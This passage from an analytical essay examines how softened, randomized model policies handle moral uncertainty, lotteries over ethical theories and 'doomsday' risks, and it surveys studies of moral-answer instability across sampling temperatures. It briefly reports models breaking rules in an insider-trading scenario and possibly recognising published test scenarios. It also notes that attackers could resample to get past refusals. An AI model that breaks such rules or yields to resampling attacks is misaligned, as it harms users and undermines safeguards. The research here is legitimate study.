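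Drawing a theory at random also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose a person is evenly split between average and total utilitarianism, and an act scores +5 on the first and −100 on the second, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. Under the random dictator rule, the person performs the act half the time.

The softened policy does better on two of these points. The act's summed reward is −47.5, so at β = 1, with equal reference probabilities, the policy almost never performs it. The policy also can't favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the odds of A against C always equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. But it samples again in every conversation, so it shares the inconsistency.

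### The lottery in the softened policy

The softened policy avoids the random dictator's blindness to stakes because it doesn't draw a theory at all. Instead, it gives the response with the highest total after adding Gumbel noise to each response's score. To see why, write the score as

s(y) = R(y) + β log π_ref(y)

and draw a separate random number E(y) for each response from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The quantity −β log E(y) then has a Gumbel distribution with scale β, so the winner is the response with the highest value of

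s(y) − β log E(y)

Dividing by −β and exponentiating shows that the winner is also the response with the lowest value of

E(y) / exp(s(y)/β)

Think of this value as the time at which an alarm clock rings. The clock for y rings at a rate of exp(s(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Among independent clocks of this kind, the chance that a given one rings first is its share of the total rate:

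π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z = π_β(y)

So the softened policy maximizes noisy scores. At β = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, not much less than B's lead of 1.6 over A in summed reward.

The credences enter R before any noise is added, and the noise doesn't depend on them. So the softened policy kept randomizing even when Jane was certain of one theory, whereas a random dictator would always have followed that theory.

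A developer who wanted a lottery over theories could train a separate policy for each principle and pick one at random, with probability equal to the credence in its principle. This mixture adds the policies' probabilities, whereas multi-objective decoding multiplies them. All the trained policies in the table have β = 1.

| Lottery | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average R | Average on honesty | Average on avoiding harm |
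|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Mixture of separately trained policies | 0.587 | 0.020 | 0.393 | 5.24 | 6.03 | 4.07 |
| Softened policy | 0.528 | 0.436 | 0.036 | 6.63 | 8.77 | 3.41 |
| Bargaining, then a vote | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.60 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

The mixture is nearly a random dictator, because each separate policy almost always gives the response that scores highest on its own principle. The mixture and the random dictator both have a lower average R than the untrained model's 5.56. The softened policy has a much higher average R, but it achieves this by adding the rewards before sampling, which requires the common scale that a lottery over theories was supposed to make unnecessary.

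Some moral lotteries also allow compromise. Someone unsure of her credences could draw her credence in honesty at random and give the response that is best at that value. If she draws it from a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2, which has a mean of 0.6, she gives A 21.6% of the time, B 72.0% and C 6.5%, for an average R of 7.02. Unlike the softened policy, this lottery randomizes over a moral credence. Its average R is higher than the softened policy's but lower than that of always giving B.

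### The missed compromise and the doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case that shows how choosing between theories at random can go wrong. One theory scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and its rival scores them at 100, 99 and 0. The second action almost fully satisfies both theories, but a random dictator never picks it because it always takes the top-scoring action of whichever theory is drawn.

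The softened policy passes this test easily. With equal credences, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the middle action leads by 49 points, and the policy picks it practically every time. If all the scores were ten times smaller, the policy would still pick it 98.5% of the time. With the original scores, a mixture of separately trained policies would pick it 26.9% of the time. In the family secret case, the softened policy only partly passes, mainly because the reference model rarely gives B.

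The other case is a "doomsday button", such as an action that shuts down the internet forever. Pressing it is terrible according to theories with a combined credence of 99.9%, but a theory with the remaining 0.1% strongly favours it. A random dictator presses the button once in 1,000 decisions on average, and has a 99% chance of pressing it at least once in about 4,600 decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that any lottery that gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence will lead to the button being pressed if repeated often enough.

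The danger is much smaller with the softened policy because it doesn't give theories proportional influence over the choice. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, pressing the button scores −1,000 and −10,000 under the two main theories. Their weighted scores put pressing it about 6,460 points below the best action, so at β = 1 the softened policy would effectively never press it unless pressing it scored millions of points under the third theory.

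The size of this gap depends on the units, however. Suppose the reward models compress their scores, so that a catastrophic response trails an acceptable one by only 10 points. If the reference model gives it one ten-thousandth as often, its odds at β = 1 are

(1/10,000) × exp(−10) ≈ 4.5 in a billion

Across a billion responses to prompts like this, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 99%. At β = 2 the expected number of catastrophes is about 670, and at β = 0.5 the chance of even one is about 0.02%. Lowering β reduces the risk very quickly but never to zero, whereas the maximizing rule never gives the risky response.

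Ecoffet and Lehman consider drawing once, before deployment, and keeping the result. They doubt this would work, because many teams would deploy agents and each would make its own draw. Every change in the credences would also seem to require a new draw. For a softened policy, a single draw would end the inconsistency between conversations but leave the expected R at 6.63. There would be a 52.8% chance that every user with this question got A.

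### Different answers to the same question

The softened policy gives two people who ask an identical question the same chance of each answer, but that doesn't justify randomizing when the model can give B to everyone. The coin is fair to the two patients because there is only one kidney, and advice is not scarce in that way. A clinic with enough vaccine for all its patients couldn't justify a lottery by pointing out that everyone had the same chance of a dose.

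The lottery can also make the advice impossible to follow. Suppose two siblings separately ask the model about the same relative. At β = 1 they get different responses 53% of the time. In 46% of cases one hears A and the other B, and if the one who hears A tells everything at once, the other can no longer tell it in stages. Always giving A or always giving B would avoid this.

A user who dislikes the result can ask again. Someone hoping for permission to keep silent has a 3.6% chance of getting C on each attempt, and about a 52% chance of getting it at least once in 20 attempts. Asking until the preferred answer appears makes the lottery unfair, as it would if a doctor let one patient's family keep tossing a coin until it landed their way.

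Refusals of harmful requests have the same weakness. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. At temperature 0, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed between seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from hardware arithmetic and from the model that judged the responses. Larsen points out that attackers could exploit this randomness to get past safeguards.

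### How much sampling changes moral answers

Other recent experiments measure how consistently models answer moral questions. They vary or fix the sampling temperature T, not β, and nobody knows the true R for their questions. We can therefore use them to learn how often the answer depends on the random draw, but not how much choiceworthiness is lost as a result.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports the largest temperature effect. The study put seven models in a scenario that tempts an agent to trade on inside information, with 300 runs at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at T = 0 and in 53.3% at T = 0.6. Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at essentially zero throughout, though they may have learned to recognize this published scenario.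 Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Lowering T would have reduced violations by DeepSeek and Qwen but not by Mistral, whose usual choice was to break the rules.

In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues gave nine models three new dilemmas at T = 0.7. One of their measures is decisiveness, which is 1 if a model always makes the same choice and 0 if it makes each of two choices half the time:

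D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the rate at which the model chooses one of the two actions, and the average is over five levels of stakes. In a dilemma about whether to answer a customer's privacy question or just send a link, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. For the choice between giving B and not giving it, the softened policy at β = 1 would score about 0.02.

Answers to ordinary moral questions seem steadier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 everyday conflicts posted on Reddit. At T = 0.4, the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of repeated, identical questions. The study also measured the entropy of the verdicts on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five verdicts equally often). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. The family secret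 example at β = 1, with probabilities of 52.8%, 43.6% and 3.6%, would score 0.51, so it is much more random than these models usually are.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on 100 scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Across three samples, the yes-or-no verdict varied on at most 7 scenarios in any configuration. The ethical framework a model named as its basis varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, so a model may change its stated moral theory without changing its verdict. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements on 15 models at a temperature of 0.5.

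Some researchers conclude that temperature hardly matters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that four models chose at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no significant difference. *EMNLP* (2025) tested models in the role of teachers and found that temperature had little effect on their level of moral reasoning. These results are compatible with the instability above, because overall frequencies can stay the same while individual answers change. For example, if a model gave A to half its users and B to the other half, the totals would stay the same even if the two groups swapped answers. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the consistency of repeated answers directly, for five OpenAI models playing different characters, and found that it fell rapidly as temperature rose.

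Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the instability mostly in morally ambiguous cases, and in Larsen's study responses to requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than responses to requests about self-harm. The softened formula predicts this pattern without any moral judgment about when to randomize, so the pattern doesn't show that models randomize because morality is unclear. Noise changes the winner mainly when two responses have similar values of s. If they also have similar values of R, the change affects R little. But A and B differ by 1.6 in R, even though they differ by only 0.19 in s at β = 1.

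Inconsistency also has sources other than sampling, and their effects are sometimes larger. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the configured sampling temperature did not account for all the noise in two open models' moral verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a conflict from a neutral point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. In Libert and colleagues' dilemmas, paraphrases that preserved every morally relevant fact changed one model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. A fair lottery would give people with the same problem the same chances, however they described it. In these models the chances depend on the description, and setting T to zero wouldn't change that.

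### Ties and incomparable options

Randomizing is easiest to defend when the options tie. The maximizing rule then permits any of them, and a lottery may be better than a fixed way of breaking the tie. If a model advising hospitals always broke ties in favour of the patient listed first, the patient listed second would never get the kidney in a tie.

But the softened policy uses the wrong odds here. Tied responses keep their reference odds, so if the reference model names the first patient 70% of the time, the policy does too, at every β. Fairness between equal claims requires 50%. A family that reads "the first patient should have the kidney" also doesn't know that there was a draw, so it can't check that the draw was fair, as it could by watching a coin toss.

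The model could instead recommend tossing a coin. If fairness matters, that recommendation might score 9 while naming either patient scores 8, and the maximizing rule would then recommend the coin every time. So the rule can support a fair lottery without the policy being random. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities for the three responses, the softened policy would recommend the coin 57.6% of the time and name a patient the other 42.4%.

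Models seldom make this recommendation without being trained to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 choices between two patients, 60 times each, at a temperature of 1. The models chose the less popular patient in 0.24% to 6.19% of responses, compared with 17.31% for human participants. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

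The team then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions, and the models chose to flip a coin more often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training can make a model more indecisive without teaching it when indecision is appropriate.

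There is also a good case for lotteries when options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If honesty and avoiding harm share no scale, and only A and C are available, there may be no fact about which option is better. Picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, is then a reasonable way to decide. This defence doesn't apply to the softened policy, because the policy needs R, and R exists only if the two principles can be compared.

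Randomizing is easier to defend when the principles are only partially comparable. Suppose someone accepts a range of exchange rates between them, and A is best at some of those rates, B at others, and C at none. She could defend a lottery between A and B, since neither is clearly better, but not one that includes C. The softened policy at β = 1 still gives C to about one user in 28.
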